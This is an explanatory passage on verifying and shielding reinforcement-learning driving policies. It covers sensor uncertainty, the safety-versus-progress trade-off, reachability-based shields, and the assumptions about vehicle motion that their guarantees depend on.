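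Small measurement errors are easier to handle than cars the sensors miss. In *An online verification framework for motion planning of self-driving vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff check each planned path while allowing for uncertain measurements. In the single-lane example, suppose the sensors measure the car ahead as 55 metres away and driving at 20 m/s, with possible errors of 3 metres and 1 m/s. Idling needs a gap of 52.5 metres at the measured speed, so the measured gap is enough. But in the worst case, the car ahead is 52 metres away and drives at 19 m/s, and idling needs 56.4 metres, so the shield should block idling.

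### Progress lost to caution

Every such allowance makes the shield block more actions. Predicting all possible positions has the same effect, because the range of positions grows with the square of time. If a car can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s², its possible positions span 5 metres after one second and 20 metres after two. In dense traffic these ranges soon cover most of the road, and Krasowski and colleagues found that their car drove more cautiously there than human drivers do. This caution may help explain why the car reached its goal less often, although average speeds stayed close to those of the recorded drivers.

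A shield can prevent collisions without reducing how often the car reaches its goal. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) tested a shield for continuous steering and acceleration in 2,000 traffic scenarios. Collisions fell from 10 to zero, and goals reached rose from 1,907 to 1,925. In one scenario, the unshielded car changed lane too early and hit a truck, while the shielded car waited for room and reached its goal. Each check took 0.043 seconds. However, Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, note that this shield guarantees safety only for the seconds covered by its plan, so it can permit manoeuvres that a shield with no time limit on its guarantee would have to block.

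### The model of motion behind the check

A shield requires the same knowledge of how cars move as a proof completed before the drive. Prebet and colleagues use one formula both to verify their network and to check its actions during the drive. If the brakes are weaker than the formula assumes, neither guarantee holds.

The most common weakness of driving shields, which mask or replace a policy's unsafe actions, is how they account for other drivers' behaviour. Wang and Althoff list 15 shields for discrete actions, and only four of them guarantee safety for an unlimited time. All four predict other cars' behaviour from physical limits and traffic rules. Among the rest, one calculates safe distances by assuming constant speeds, another keeps a constant gap, and a third treats braking as always safe, even at intersections.

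The assumed braking rate matters just as much. Krasowski and colleagues calculate safe distances with a maximum deceleration of 11.5 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.32 seconds. For a car at 25 m/s behind one at 20 m/s, this gives a safe distance of 17.8 metres, compared with 77.5 metres in the earlier RSS example.

The model must also match what the car does when it receives the replacement action:

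| Study | What slowing down means |
|---|---|
| Prebet and colleagues | The action sets the deceleration directly |
| Tran and colleagues | Not specified on the project page |
| Bombarda and colleagues | The action lowers a target speed |
| Krasowski and colleagues | There is no such action, and the fail-safe cruise control sets the acceleration |
| Yan and colleagues | The action sets a target below the current speed |

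A shield written for the first definition would give no guarantee with the third, even though both use the same action name.

Software in the car can compare the model with what is happening on the road, which a proof completed in advance cannot do. The method behind the ranking shield normally includes such a test and applies the safety check only while the surroundings behave as modelled. But in highway-env, the traffic differed from the model so often that this test would have switched the shield off in most situations. Prebet and colleagues therefore reduced the test to checking whether the car was inside the invariant. The shield then worked in their drives, but it could no longer detect, for example, that a car ahead was braking harder than the model allows.

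Researchers are trying to learn such models from data. In a 2026 tutorial at the programming conference ECOOP, Bettina Könighofer treats an accurate model of the surroundings as the central assumption of shielding and covers recent progress in learning one. A learned model could capture how drivers really behave, but a shield that relies on it would inherit its errors in situations that are rare in the data, such as emergency stops.
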